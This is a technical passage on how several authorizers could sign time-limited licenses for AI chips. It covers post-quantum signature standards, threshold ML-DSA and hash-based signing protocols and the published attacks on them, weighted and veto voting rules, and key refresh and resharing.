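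Splitting the private key into shares does not protect it from a quantum computer, because the attacker can calculate the key from the public key in the chip without obtaining any shares. One such calculation would break FROST or threshold BLS, and three would break a 3-of-5 signature list. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this.

### Standards and deadlines

In August 2024 NIST published two signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken only modestly. NIST had already approved two other hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. Both are "stateful", meaning the signer must record which parts of its key it has used.

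A NIST draft from November 2024 would deprecate RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). The US National Security Agency set a tighter schedule for firmware in national security systems. In its CNSA 2.0 rules, announced in 2022, the agency told suppliers to prefer quantum-resistant signatures by 2025 and to use only those by 2030. The rules allow LMS, XMSS and the largest version of ML-DSA.

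| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | One signature (bytes) | Three signatures (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, for comparison | 32 | 64 | 192 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 7,260 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 9,927 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 13,881 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 | 7,856 | 23,568 |
| LMS, about a million signatures per key | 56 | 1,772 | 5,316 |
| XMSS, about a million signatures per key | 68 | 2,820 | 8,460 |

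SLH-DSA signatures may get smaller. Dang (2025), writing for NIST, asked users about versions that shrink signatures by limiting how many each key can make, and one respondent recommended them for firmware. By June 2026 the proposal had become a draft standard, SP 800-230, and public comments on it were being announced on the mailing list pqc-forum (2026).

### What larger signatures change

Three ML-DSA-65 signatures take 9,927 bytes, about 52 times as much as three Ed25519 signatures. The five public keys grow from 160 bytes to 9,760. One joint signature would save 6,618 bytes per license, compared with 128 bytes for Ed25519. For a million chips that check licenses in firmware, a joint signature would reduce the signature data sent out from 9.9 gigabytes to 3.3, a saving that hardly matters.

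Memory requirements matter more for small security blocks. One ML-DSA-65 public key has 15,616 bits, so at one transistor per bit, five keys would need almost twice the 40,000 transistors in a whole block. The block could instead store a 256-bit hash of the table of signers' keys, and each license could carry the keys themselves. But checking an ML-DSA signature also takes working memory. The calculation uses polynomials of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long, and storing one polynomial in ordinary on-chip memory takes about 35,000 transistors. LMS fits better because five of its keys take 2,240 bits and checking a signature requires little more than repeated hashing.

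Two billion licenses a day would need 20 terabytes of ML-DSA signatures. If each chip has its own Merkle tree, all of its blocks can share one set of three signatures, which reduces the total to 20 gigabytes plus the hashes.

Authorizers who use a signature list can adopt any of these standards as soon as the chips can verify its signatures. Each authorizer makes a new key pair and signs as before. Reconstructed keys also work, except with LMS and XMSS, because NIST requires signers to keep those keys in hardware that never exports them. An ML-DSA private key, for example, is generated from a 32-byte seed, which the authorizers can split with Shamir's method. Joint signing needs a new protocol for each algorithm.

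### Why ML-DSA is hard to sign jointly

An ML-DSA signature closely resembles a Schnorr signature. The signer picks a secret nonce *y*, calculates *c* by hashing a commitment to *y* together with the message, and answers with *z* = *y* + *c* · *s*. In ML-DSA-65, *y* and *z* are lists of 1,280 whole numbers, and the private key *s* contains only numbers from −4 to 4. The chip checks an equation and the size of every number in *z*, which must be small. Without the size limit, anyone could forge a signature by solving ordinary linear equations.

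Because *y* and *c* · *s* are small, their sum *z* can leak the key. Suppose *y* lies between −10 and 10, and *c* · *s* between −2 and 2. If *z* is 12, then *y* must be 10 and *c* · *s* must be 2. The signer therefore discards any *z* above 8 or below −8 and starts again with a new nonce. The remaining values of *z* are equally likely whatever the key is, so they reveal nothing about it. In ML-DSA-65, *y* goes up to 524,288 and *c* · *s* up to 196, and all 1,280 numbers in *z* pass this check about 62 percent of the time. A similar check on a second part of the key passes about 32 percent of the time, so a signature takes five attempts on average.

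A single signer discards failed attempts, but three authorizers must learn that an attempt failed without showing one another the rejected *z*, which would leak information about the signing key.

Shamir's shares make the problem worse because they are random numbers modulo 8,380,417, the prime that ML-DSA uses, so they are usually not small. The weights can be just as large. When A, B and D combined their shares earlier, D's weight was 1/3, which is 5,586,945 modulo this prime. D would need a very large nonce to hide its part, and the chip would reject the sum as too large. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), schemes that use such large nonces have signatures of about 17 kilobytes, five times the standard size.

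### Joint ML-DSA signatures for small groups

The most practical solution so far resembles the padlocks that Shamir wanted to avoid. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues create several small private keys and add them up. A 3-of-5 rule needs ten keys, one for each possible group of three authorizers, and each authorizer gets the keys for the six groups it belongs to. Any three authorizers together hold all ten keys, while any two lack the key that belongs to the other three.

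To sign a license, A, B and D first divide the ten keys among themselves, so that two of them use four each and the third uses two. They then go through three rounds:

1. Each picks a nonce and sends the others a hash of its commitment.
2. Each reveals the commitment.
3. Each calculates its own *z* and sends it only if it passes that signer's rejection check.

Anyone can add up the three answers. The sum uses no Shamir weights, so it usually stays small enough to pass the chip's check. The signers run several copies of the process in parallel, which gives each attempt at least an even chance of producing a signature.

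Under a 3-of-5 rule with ML-DSA-44, each signer sends about 74 kilobytes per attempt and roughly 150 kilobytes per license. The computation takes about two milliseconds on a laptop. In a test with four signers in Taipei, Virginia and London, an attempt took three quarters of a second. The output is an ordinary ML-DSA signature, and the security proof covers up to 2⁵⁰ signing requests.

The number of small keys grows quickly with the size of the group. Celi and colleagues give settings for up to six authorizers, and estimate that with eight, each signer would need up to 70 megabytes per signing attempt. Del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026) presented the scheme to NIST as *Mithril*, with a target of eight authorizers. *Pebble*, a variation by Silence Laboratories, draws the nonces from a different distribution.

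Mithril can also split an existing ML-DSA private key, though this lowers security by 7 to 12 bits. A chip maker could therefore build one public key into its chips now and add joint signing later, but whoever first held the private key might have kept a copy.

### Larger groups

*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) uses general methods for computing on shared secrets. The signers carry out the rejection check on shares, so nobody sees a rejected *z*. The protocol has no upper limit on group size, and de Castro (2026) suggests up to 64 signers. But it requires an honest majority among the participating signers. According to Celi and colleagues, three signers can tolerate one corrupt member and five can tolerate two. To match the protection of a 3-of-5 rule, all five authorizers would have to join every session, so one absence would prevent a license from being signed.

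Celi and colleagues also compare Mithril with Trilithium, a protocol for exactly two signers, and with Threshold Raccoon and Ringtail, which use lattice signatures designed for joint signing. The ML-DSA figures are for ML-DSA-44 and are averages that include failed attempts.

| Scheme | Signers | Rounds per signature | Data per signer | Does a standard ML-DSA check accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
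| Mithril | Up to 6 | 6 | 21 kB to 1.05 MB | Yes |
| Quorus, with five signers | Any number | 23 to 79, plus preparation | 0.7 to 1.5 MB, plus preparation | Yes |
| Trilithium | 2 | 60, plus preparation | 0.4 MB, plus 234 MB from a trusted party | Yes |
| Threshold Raccoon | Up to 1,024 | 3 | 40 kB | No, signatures are 12.4 kB |
| Ringtail | Up to 1,024 | 2 | 613 kB | No, signatures are 13.4 kB |

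A fourth ML-DSA protocol, TALUS, was meant to support any number of signers and need only one or two rounds after preparation. In July 2026, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot 2026), by one of Mithril's designers, showed that anyone who watched the authorizers create their key could calculate it. TALUS published disguised shares, as Feldman's method does, but it disguised them by multiplying them by ML-DSA's public matrix instead of using powers of *g*, and that multiplication can be undone with linear algebra.

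A month later, Jo (2026) broke a revised version in *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*. Suppose A and B are corrupt and also control the coordinator. They sign one license with C and another with D, using the same pooled nonce both times. C and D each use their part only once, so neither notices the reuse, but subtracting one signature from the other removes the nonce and reveals the key.

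The current version of the protocol, described in *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026), limits each key to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) signatures, after which the authorizers must create a new public key. A million chips with individual licenses would therefore need 62 keys for each round of renewals. The danger was in a joint protocol only months old. ML-DSA itself was unaffected, so authorizers who signed separately with it would not have been exposed.

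### Hash-based signatures and reused state

A hash-based signature reveals selected points in chains of hashes. A tiny version could sign one digit from 0 to 3. The signer picks two secret numbers and hashes each three times in a row, and the two results are the public key. To sign the digit *d*, the signer reveals the first secret hashed *d* times and the second hashed 3 − *d* times. A chip hashes the first value 3 − *d* more times and the second *d* more times, then compares the results with the public key.

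Someone who has seen a signature on 1 and wants to forge one on 2 can hash the first value once more, but would also have to undo a hash in the second chain. If the signer then uses the same chains to sign 3, it reveals the second secret unhashed. Anyone who has seen both signatures can now sign 2, so each set of chains is safe for only one signature.

An LMS key is a Merkle tree of many such sets, and the state is the record of which ones the signer has used. Restoring a signing machine from a backup can roll this record back and cause the machine to reuse a set. To avoid this, an authorizer can reserve separate ranges of sets for its main and backup modules. One round of a million licenses would also use up almost all of a tree with 2²⁰ sets. Batching solves this problem, since 2¹⁵ sets would last 90 years at one signature a day. SLH-DSA needs no state because it chooses from so many sets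 that repeats do little harm, which is why its signatures are so large.

Joint signing is awkward because hash functions, unlike the equations in Schnorr or BLS signatures, can't be divided into parts that signers add together. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that evaluating one standard hash function on shared secrets takes millions of arithmetic gates. For LMS, a dealer could instead calculate every value in every chain ahead of time and split each one into shares. The authorizers would then release only the shares needed for a given license, which would combine into a normal LMS signature. Everyone would have to trust the dealer, and with chains of 256 values, each authorizer would have to store about 280 kilobytes of shares per future signature.

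Shared state is also harder to protect than one signer's state. If A and B are corrupt, they can use the same set of chains with C for one license and with D for another, much as in Jo's attack. C and D each see the set only once, so neither notices the reuse. The authorizers could prevent this by giving each of the ten trios its own range of sets, because every trio has at least one honest member, who would notice a repeat.

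### NIST's threshold call

None of these joint protocols is a standard yet. NIST has received 60 previews in three rounds. They include Mithril, Quorus and TALUS for ML-DSA, one for Falcon (another lattice scheme that NIST has selected), and Haystack and TALH for hash-based signatures. Full submissions, with specifications and working code, were originally due in October 2026 (Brandao, 2026, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*), but NIST then decided to confirm the deadline only after the third round of talks. Authorizers who need quantum resistance now would have to use a signature list, a reconstructed key or a protocol that NIST hasn't begun to evaluate in full.

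### The HAWK attack

The preview list also includes Kettle, a joint version of the HAWK signature scheme. Its proposal is dated September 19, seven weeks after HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme.

On May 14, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to a third round (*Nine Candidates*, 2026). NIST wanted alternatives in case someone broke the lattice problems behind ML-DSA, and HAWK was attractive partly because it relies on a different lattice problem, as *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) explains. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that experts had missed in two years of review. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

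The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed that finding the key requires solving a standard lattice problem in about half as many dimensions as the scheme's size suggests. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys remained impractical to attack but would have to double in size to regain their intended strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

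On December 1, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems related to ML-DSA. It exploits the algebraic structure that makes ML-DSA efficient. The algorithm's advantage appears as that structure grows, but ML-DSA fixes the structure's size. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that ML-DSA remains unbroken, and Ryan agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). A chip maker choosing an algorithm for ten years still has to allow for future advances in attacks.

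### Which failures a mixed list survives

When the authorizers on a signature list use different algorithms, whoever breaks one algorithm can forge the signatures of all *a* authorizers that use it. The forger then needs only *m* − *a* more signatures, so fewer than *m* authorizers should use the same algorithm. After chips stop accepting the broken algorithm, the remaining authorizers can keep issuing licenses only if *n* − *a* is at least *m*. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both conditions limit each algorithm to two authorizers, so the list needs at least three algorithms.

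The signature algorithms must also have different weaknesses. Someone with a large quantum computer could forge all five votes under the earlier mix of RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA. Suppose instead that A and B use ML-DSA, C and D use LMS, and E uses Ed25519.

| What goes wrong | Votes the forger gets | Votes still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks ML-DSA | 2 | 1 |
| C repeats a set of LMS chains | 1 | 2 |
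| A quantum computer breaks Ed25519 | 1 | 2 |
| A quantum computer breaks Ed25519 and someone breaks ML-DSA | 3 | None |
| The chip's counting code has a serious bug | Up to 5 | None |

The list survives one broken algorithm, but with a smaller margin. After a break in ML-DSA, a single corrupt official at C, D or E could complete a forged license. If C and D had chosen HAWK, the July attack would have put their two votes in doubt, and the other three authorizers would have been just enough to approve licenses. Every license would have depended on the weakened scheme if all five had chosen it. But using three algorithms makes it more likely that at least one will fail.

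Requiring every authorizer to sign with two algorithms gives better protection. If A's vote counts only when both its Ed25519 and ML-DSA signatures are valid, breaking only one algorithm gives a forger no votes. Three such pairs take 10,119 bytes, only 192 more than three ML-DSA signatures alone. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recommends this pairing to guard against software errors, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026). He demonstrated two kinds of bug that expose an ML-DSA key within a second, and estimated that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries would have severe flaws when first released. Joint signers can do the same by producing one FROST signature and one joint ML-DSA signature for each license.

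*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends mixing algorithms among a chip's security blocks. This also makes forgery harder, because someone who breaks ECDSA unlocks only the ECDSA blocks, and the chip can't work without the others. Some blocks could work without cryptography. In one design, a block and its authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After a hundred licenses, an attacker might know half of the bits and have to guess 25 of the 50 requested, which would take about a year at one guess per second. A quantum computer wouldn't help find random bits the attacker has never seen. But a block like this can't identify who supplied the answer, so a 3-of-5 rule would require separate secrets for each authorizer. That would take 50,000 bits, which is more than the number of transistors in the main design's entire block.

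## Vetoes, weighted votes and combined designs

Under a 3-of-5 rule, any authorizer can take the place of any other. States with very different amounts of power may want a different rule, such as one that gives one state a veto, gives another extra votes, or requires approval from each of two rival blocs. In an appendix to *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie compare several such rules for deciding who may change the firmware that governs AI chips.

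### Unanimity for changes, a majority for extensions

In their basic arrangement, the approvers are major states or groups of states. All of them must sign new firmware, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the current version before it expires.

Unanimity keeps one political camp from using the chips against another. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver slows agreement. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group of approvers, in which smaller states could share one signature.

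The extension rule exists in case talks fail. Without it, every chip would then lock down when the old version expired, and any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. If a majority can extend the old version, a refusal only keeps the existing rules in force.

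The main alternative is a supermajority vote, in which some states, and perhaps large companies, have more votes than others. If a change takes seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula, *n* − *m*, gives three, which is one too few.) The other voters could outvote a state with three votes and slow down a type of chip used mostly by that state, or pressure it to share its technology. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block changes. They might accept fewer if they couldn't predict who would be in the minority, since the same rule would let them restrain another state that became too powerful.

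### Who can switch the chips off

For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough. All of those states would then have to refuse before a chip shut down. With three states, the possible rules work like this:

| Signatures needed | Can one state keep a chip running? | Can one state shut it down? |
|---|---|---|
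| 1 of 3 | Yes | No, all three must refuse |
| 2 of 3 | No | No, two must refuse |
| 3 of 3 | No | Yes |

Vetoing a rule change leaves the old rules in force, at least until they expire, but vetoing a license stops the chip, because it can't run without a signed license. This is why Ansari describes time-limited licenses as remote off-switches.

The 1-of-3 rule protects each state from a shutdown by the other two, but a thief needs only one key to forge licenses. The rule also defeats one of the purposes Aarne and Petrie have in mind, denying licenses to chips that a government says it has lost, because a government that falsely reported the loss could license the chips by itself.

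A shutdown would be less drastic if chips without valid permission could still run small computations under permanent baseline rules. Aarne and Petrie think states might then be more willing to accept being outvoted, though major states would still object to losing access to frontier research. They expect baseline rules to be very hard to build into early versions, and they add that nobody could fix a security flaw in the rules without the chip owners' cooperation.

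### Three rules on a signature list

Here are three possible rules for licenses that a simple count can't express:

- **A veto for A.** A must sign, along with at least two of B, C, D and E.
- **Two votes for B.** B's signature counts twice, everyone else's counts once, and a license needs three votes.
- **Two blocs.** A sixth authorizer, F, joins. At least two of A, B and C must sign, and so must at least two of D, E and F.

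The third rule follows an example in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990), where a treaty requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to agree to an action. A plain 4-of-6 rule would let three Russians and one American authorize the action.

With a signature list, the chip already collects the names of everyone whose signature is valid, so only the final test changes. The chip can check that A is among at least three names, add up votes instead of names, or count each bloc separately. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing digital identities, has a format that covers all three rules. It assigns each signer a fraction, and the fractions of those who sign must add up to at least 1. If there are several lists of signers, every list must reach 1.

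| Rule | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for A | A: 1 | B, C, D, E: 1/2 each |
| Two votes for B | B: 2/3; A, C, D, E: 1/3 each | |
| Two blocs | A, B, C: 1/2 each | D, E, F: 1/2 each |

A chip maker could write this test once, and the authorizers could later change the rule by editing the numbers in the signer table. Whole numbers of votes would be safer than decimal fractions, because adding 0.1 ten times in ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly less than 1. The same test works for an aggregated BLS signature, since its bitmap shows who signed.

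Giving B a second vote lets A and B issue a license together, so a thief needs two keys instead of three. It also lets A and B approve one document while C, D and E approve a conflicting one, without any authorizer signing both. Requiring four of the six votes solves both problems, because B then needs two partners and any two quorums share at least one member.

### The same rules with one shared key

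A chip that checks one joint signature can't identify the signers, so the authorizers have to build any vetoes or vote weights into the way they split the key.

The simplest way to give B two votes is to give it two shares. Shamir suggested this in 1979 for a company whose president would get three shares, each vice president two and each executive one. In the earlier example, B's second share could be the height of the parabola at *x* = 6, which is 1. Together, A and B now have three points, with heights 15, 16 and 1 and weights 12/5, −3/2 and 1/10. Multiplying each height by its weight and adding the results gives 36 − 24 + 1/10. Since 1/10 is 12 modulo 17, the sum is 24, which reduces to the key, 7.

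Simmons objected that the most important members would then have to guard the most secret information. This was a serious problem for people who had to memorize codes, but a signing machine can easily store another 32 bytes. The extra storage could still matter where some members have thousands of votes. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) builds on a method in which an extra vote adds much less overhead than an extra share. FROST is designed for signers with one share each, so B would have to act as two signers. Yandle's *Weighted Schnorr Threshold Signatures* (2023) describes a version in which such a signer sends less data.

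Extra shares can also give A a veto. If A has three shares, the others have one each, and signing takes five, then A needs two partners and the other four can't sign without A. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (Schillinger and Schindelhauer, 2019) describes a way to give A a veto with only one share per person. The dealer adds a random number to the key, gives that number to A, and splits the total among the others. If the key is 7 and A's number is 9, the dealer splits 16 among B to E so that any two of them can recover it, and whoever rebuilds the key subtracts 9 to get 7.

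Giving members extra shares cannot produce the two-bloc rule. Suppose each member of the first bloc has *x* shares, each member of the second has *y*, and signing takes *t*. Two members from each bloc must be enough, so 2*x* + 2*y* ≥ *t*. Three from one bloc and one from the other must fall short, so 3*x* + *y* < *t* and *x* + 3*y* < *t*. Adding the last two gives 4*x* + 4*y* < 2*t*, or 2*x* + 2*y* < *t*, which contradicts the first condition. Unequal shares within a bloc don't help, because the same argument applies to each bloc's average. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) proves a similar result for the rule "A with B, or C with D".

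Their solution is nested sharing, in which the dealer splits the key and then splits the pieces. For the two blocs:

1. The dealer splits the key, 7, into two random numbers that add up to it modulo 17, such as 11 and 13.
2. It shares 11 among A, B and C under a 2-of-3 rule, using the line 11 + 4*x*. Their shares are 15, 2 and 6.
3. It shares 13 among D, E and F in the same way, using 13 + 6*x*. Their shares are 2, 8 and 14.
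4. A and B calculate 2 × 15 − 2 = 28, which is 11. D and E calculate 2 × 2 − 8 = −4, which is 13. Together they have the key.

Together, all three members of one bloc learn only their own half, which reveals nothing about the key. For an "or", the dealer gives the same number to both sides. The dealer can nest "and", "or" and *m*-of-*n* in any combination this way, though Benaloh and Leichter showed that for large groups most possible rules would need too many shares to be practical.

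Joint signing could also use nested shares, since the key is still a weighted sum of the signers' shares. But the FROST specification and its security proofs cover only plain thresholds, where any group with enough signers can sign, so the authorizers would need a new security analysis.

*BLISK* (Kurbatov, Hrubiian and colleagues, 2026) turns a rule made of "and" and "or" into one public key without distributed key generation. For the rule "A or B, and C or D", A and B derive a common secret from their existing keys, and either can use it. C and D do the same, and MuSig2 combines the two resulting keys. The two-bloc rule would need six such secrets, one for every pair within a bloc. Any two members of a bloc can use all three of its secrets, while one member alone can use only two. The *BLISK* software is a proof of concept that its developers don't consider ready for production.

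A shared key also can't apply different rules to different messages. If any three approvers can use it to extend the old firmware, the same three can use it to sign new firmware. Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement would therefore need two shared keys, one that all the approvers must use together and one that a majority can use, and the chip would have to check each kind of message against the right key. With a signature list, each approver needs only one key, and the chip requires a different number of signatures for each kind of message.

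### Rule changes the chip can't see

If the chip checks a list of signatures, every change to the voting rule requires sending it a new signer table. Authorizers who share a key can instead split the same key in a new way, which leaves the chip's public key unchanged. For example, they could replace a 3-of-5 rule with a veto for A without updating a million chips.

This is convenient, but A can't confirm its veto by inspecting a chip. If B, C and D kept their old shares, they could still sign without A. A signature list puts the veto in the signer table, where anyone who can read the firmware can find it. But if any three authorizers can approve a new table, B, C and D can remove A's veto, so A also needs a veto over new tables and over the firmware that reads them.

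### Institutions on the chip, officers behind them

Authorizers can combine the two methods, using a signature list between institutions and joint signing within each one. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes a similar structure for treaties. Each nation decides how many members of its own control team must agree to give its approval, and one nation's approval cannot replace another's.

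Suppose that institutions X, Y and Z have five officers each. Each institution has its own key pair and splits the private key among its officers, any three of whom can sign with FROST. A license needs signatures from two institutions:

1. Three officers at X check the license and jointly produce X's signature.
2. Three officers at Y do the same, perhaps on another day.
3. The owner gives the chip the license and both signatures.
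4. The chip verifies each one with that institution's public key and counts two valid names.

The chip stores three public keys, which take 96 bytes, and the two signatures take 128 bytes. It counts the signatures with the same procedure it uses for any signature list. An investigator can see that X and Y signed, but not which of the ten possible trios of officers at each institution took part.

The rule between the institutions determines how many officers it takes to forge or block a license:

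| Institutions needed | Fewest officers who can forge a license | Fewest officers who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 of 3 | 9 | 3 |

Under the 2-of-3 rule, a thief needs three shares from each of two institutions. All five shares from X give the thief only one vote, and two shares from every institution give none. Of the 5,005 possible groups of six officers, only 300 could issue a license.

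If all fifteen officers share a single key under an 8-of-15 rule, it takes eight officers to forge a license and eight to block one, which looks better on numbers alone. But five officers from X, two from Y and one from Z could then issue a license that Y and Z had both decided to refuse. In the combined design, two dissenting officers at Y can't commit Y to anything.

One objection is that there are more protocols to secure, since each institution has to generate its key, protect its nonces and run a coordinator. An attack on X like the THORChain theft would give the attacker only one vote, unless Y ran the same flawed software. The institutions can reduce this risk by choosing different software, or even different signing methods.

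The chip can't check what an institution does internally, though. X could promise a 3-of-5 rule but keep its whole key on one laptop, and its signatures would look the same. The other institutions would have to inspect X's arrangements or take its word for them.

Another drawback is that a license doesn't show which officers within each institution signed it. The chip could instead store all fifteen officers' public keys and require three signatures from each of two institutions. Every license would then identify the six officers who signed it. But the signatures would take up 384 bytes and the keys 480, and officers would be easier targets for bribery and threats. Every chip would also need a new table of keys whenever an officer left.

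If all three institutions must sign, the chip can check the signatures of X, Y and Z separately, which adds only 128 bytes compared with combining them into one signature with MuSig2. If an institution signs with a FROST group, combining the signatures would also require a way to put that group inside MuSig2. *Nested MuSig2* (2026) provides the first security argument for putting one MuSig2 group inside another, but everyone in such a group must sign. According to the forum post *K-of-N threshhold key generation scheme by limited shared secrets*, nobody yet has a scheme for putting a FROST group inside MuSig2, let alone a proof that it is secure. The post suggests replacing a 3-of-5 group with ten shared secrets, but warns that this is new cryptography by someone with no mathematical education.

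## Replacing signers and keys

Some AI chips will stay in use for years, and in that time an authorizer may withdraw, lose its key or turn out to be corrupt. Whether chips need an update afterwards depends on the kind of change and on how the authorizers sign.

| Change | With a shared key | With a signature list |
|---|---|---|
| New shares for the same authorizers | Refresh, with no update to chips | No exact equivalent, though authorizers can replace their own keys, which takes a new signer table |
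| A new authorizer | Resharing, with no update to chips | New signer table |
| A new threshold | Resharing, with no update to chips | New signer table |
| A new public key | Chips need the new key | New signer table |

### Refresh

A thief who steals A's share this year, D's next year and E's the year after can rebuild the key. To prevent this, Amir Herzberg, Stanislaw Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung proposed in 1995 that share holders regularly replace their shares with new ones of the same key. The holders add a second polynomial whose height at *x* = 0 is zero, which changes every share but not the key.

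In the running example, the polynomial is 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² modulo 17. Adding 2*x* + 6*x*² turns it into 7 + 5*x* + 11*x*².

| Authorizer | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| E | 11 | 7 | 1 |

With the usual weights of 3, −3 and 1, the new shares of A, B and C give 18 − 30 + 2 = −10, which is still 7 modulo 17. But a thief who combines A's old share with B's and C's new ones gets 45 − 30 + 2 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17 instead of 7. The thief therefore has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next.

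Nobody should know the whole added polynomial, because anyone who did could bring a stolen share up to date. So each authorizer picks its own polynomial with a height of zero at *x* = 0 and privately sends each of the others the height at their position. Each authorizer then adds the five heights for its position to its old share. Feldman's published values let the recipients check that each polynomial is zero at *x* = 0, since the disguised form of zero is *g*⁰ = 1. Without this check, one dishonest authorizer could change the key, and chips would reject every later license.

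With a signature list, a thief can collect keys for as long as chips accept them. The authorizers can limit this only by making new keys regularly and sending every chip a new signer table each time.

### Resharing

Suppose that C turns out to be compromised and F replaces it. Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia described a suitable method, resharing, in 1997. A quorum of the old authorizers splits its shares among the new group, again without rebuilding the key. Starting from the original shares, A, B and D could do it like this:

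1. Each picks a random parabola whose height at zero is its old share. A picks 15 + *x* + *x*², B picks 16 + *x* + 3*x*², and D picks 14 + 4*x* + 3*x*².
2. Each sends every member of the new group the height at that member's position. F, at *x* = 6, receives 6 from A, 11 from B and 10 from D.
3. Each member multiplies the three numbers by the weights for A, B and D, which are 14, −2 and 6, and adds them up. F gets 84 − 22 + 60 = 122, so its share is 3.
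4. Once the new shares have produced a valid test signature, everyone erases the old ones.

A, B, D and E end up with the shares 1, 13, 6 and 4. Together with F's share, these lie on a new parabola, 7 + 2*x* + 9*x*², whose value at zero is still the key. To switch to a 4-of-5 rule at the same time, A, B and D would pick polynomials of degree three instead of parabolas.

In the original method, A could sabotage the change by sharing out a number other than its real share. Theodore Wong, Chenxi Wang and Jeannette Wing added checks against this in 2002. A, B and D publish their starting values in disguised form, as 64¹⁵ = 30, 64¹⁶ = 66 and 64¹⁴ = 23. Anyone can raise each of these numbers to its signer's weight and multiply the results. The product must equal the public key in the chips, 34. If A had shared out 14 instead of 15, the product would be 100.

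Resharing needs a quorum of the old group. If three of the five authorizers have lost their shares, the other two can't bring in replacements, and the chips will need a new public key.

### One compromised authorizer in three arrangements

With joint signing (FROST or threshold BLS), the chips can keep checking licenses against the same public key. The new signer, F, can help sign the next license as soon as the resharing finishes, even for a chip that has been offline for a year.

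Whoever stole C's old share, 10, can't use it with the new shares. Combining it with A's and B's new shares gives 3 − 39 + 10 = −26, or 8, which is the wrong key. With their old shares, it still gives the correct key, 7, so any two other old shares that somebody failed to erase would let the thief recover the key. The chips can't detect this because the same key signs genuine licenses.

Erasure is hard to confirm, and it conflicts with the advice to keep several backups in different places. If A keeps its share on two machines and in three backups, it has to destroy five copies. It could instead encrypt every copy with a small key held in a hardware security module. Erasing that key would make every copy unreadable, including any that A had forgotten about, as long as the key hadn't leaked from the module. A should not erase its old share too early, because if three authorizers do so and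 the new shares turn out to be faulty, nobody can sign licenses.

With a signature list, F makes its own key pair, and the authorizers sign a new table that lists F instead of C. The same short file works on every chip, and owners can install it along with their next licenses. Until they do, their chips still accept C's signature toward the required total, but not F's. A forger who has C's key needs only two more keys to forge licenses for any chip that still has the old table.

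The authorizers can at least find out how many chips that is. Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm firmware updates. The chip collects information about itself and signs it with its own private key, and the chip maker keeps a record of the matching public keys. This report could include the version of the signer table. The authorizers could then refuse licenses to chips with the old table, so those chips would stop when their current allowances ran out. This works on honest owners, but a smuggler who has three old keys can sign licenses for those chips without the authorizers.

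A reconstructed key can be split again among A, B, D, E and F as easily as one used for joint signing, and the chips need no update. However, any copy of the whole key made before the split still works. If the authorizers have rebuilt the key once a day for three years, there have been more than a thousand chances to copy it. Once they know that C was compromised, they would have to check whether C ever ran or had access to the signing machine. If it did, they need a new public key.

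### Changing the public key

The authorizers also need new public keys if thieves steal a full quorum of shares or someone breaks the signature algorithm. They can easily make a new shared key by running distributed key generation again, but giving a million chips a way to verify that the key is genuine is harder.

If the old key signs the message that replaces it, a thief who has the old key can sign a competing message. Chips that receive the thief's message first will then accept only the thief's licenses and reject the genuine replacement. A chip owner working with the thief can deliberately install the thief's message first.

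With signature lists, the authorizers can avoid such a race as long as thieves have fewer than three keys. If thieves have B's and C's keys, A, D and E can still approve a table that removes both, and the thieves can't approve a table of their own. The authorizers can also replace all five keys over time, one per table. Joint signers can avoid the race as long as thieves have fewer than three shares, because they can reshare the key without changing the public key. But if the signers use a reconstructed key, thieves need only one copy of it to start the race.

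Once the thieves have a quorum, the chips need another authority to trust. Offline root keys like The Update Framework's could fill this role. If the authorizers share one licensing key, each chip could hold a second public key used only to verify replacements. The authorizers might need the matching private key only once every few years, so it would be easier to protect than the licensing key.

### How a chip accepts a new signer table

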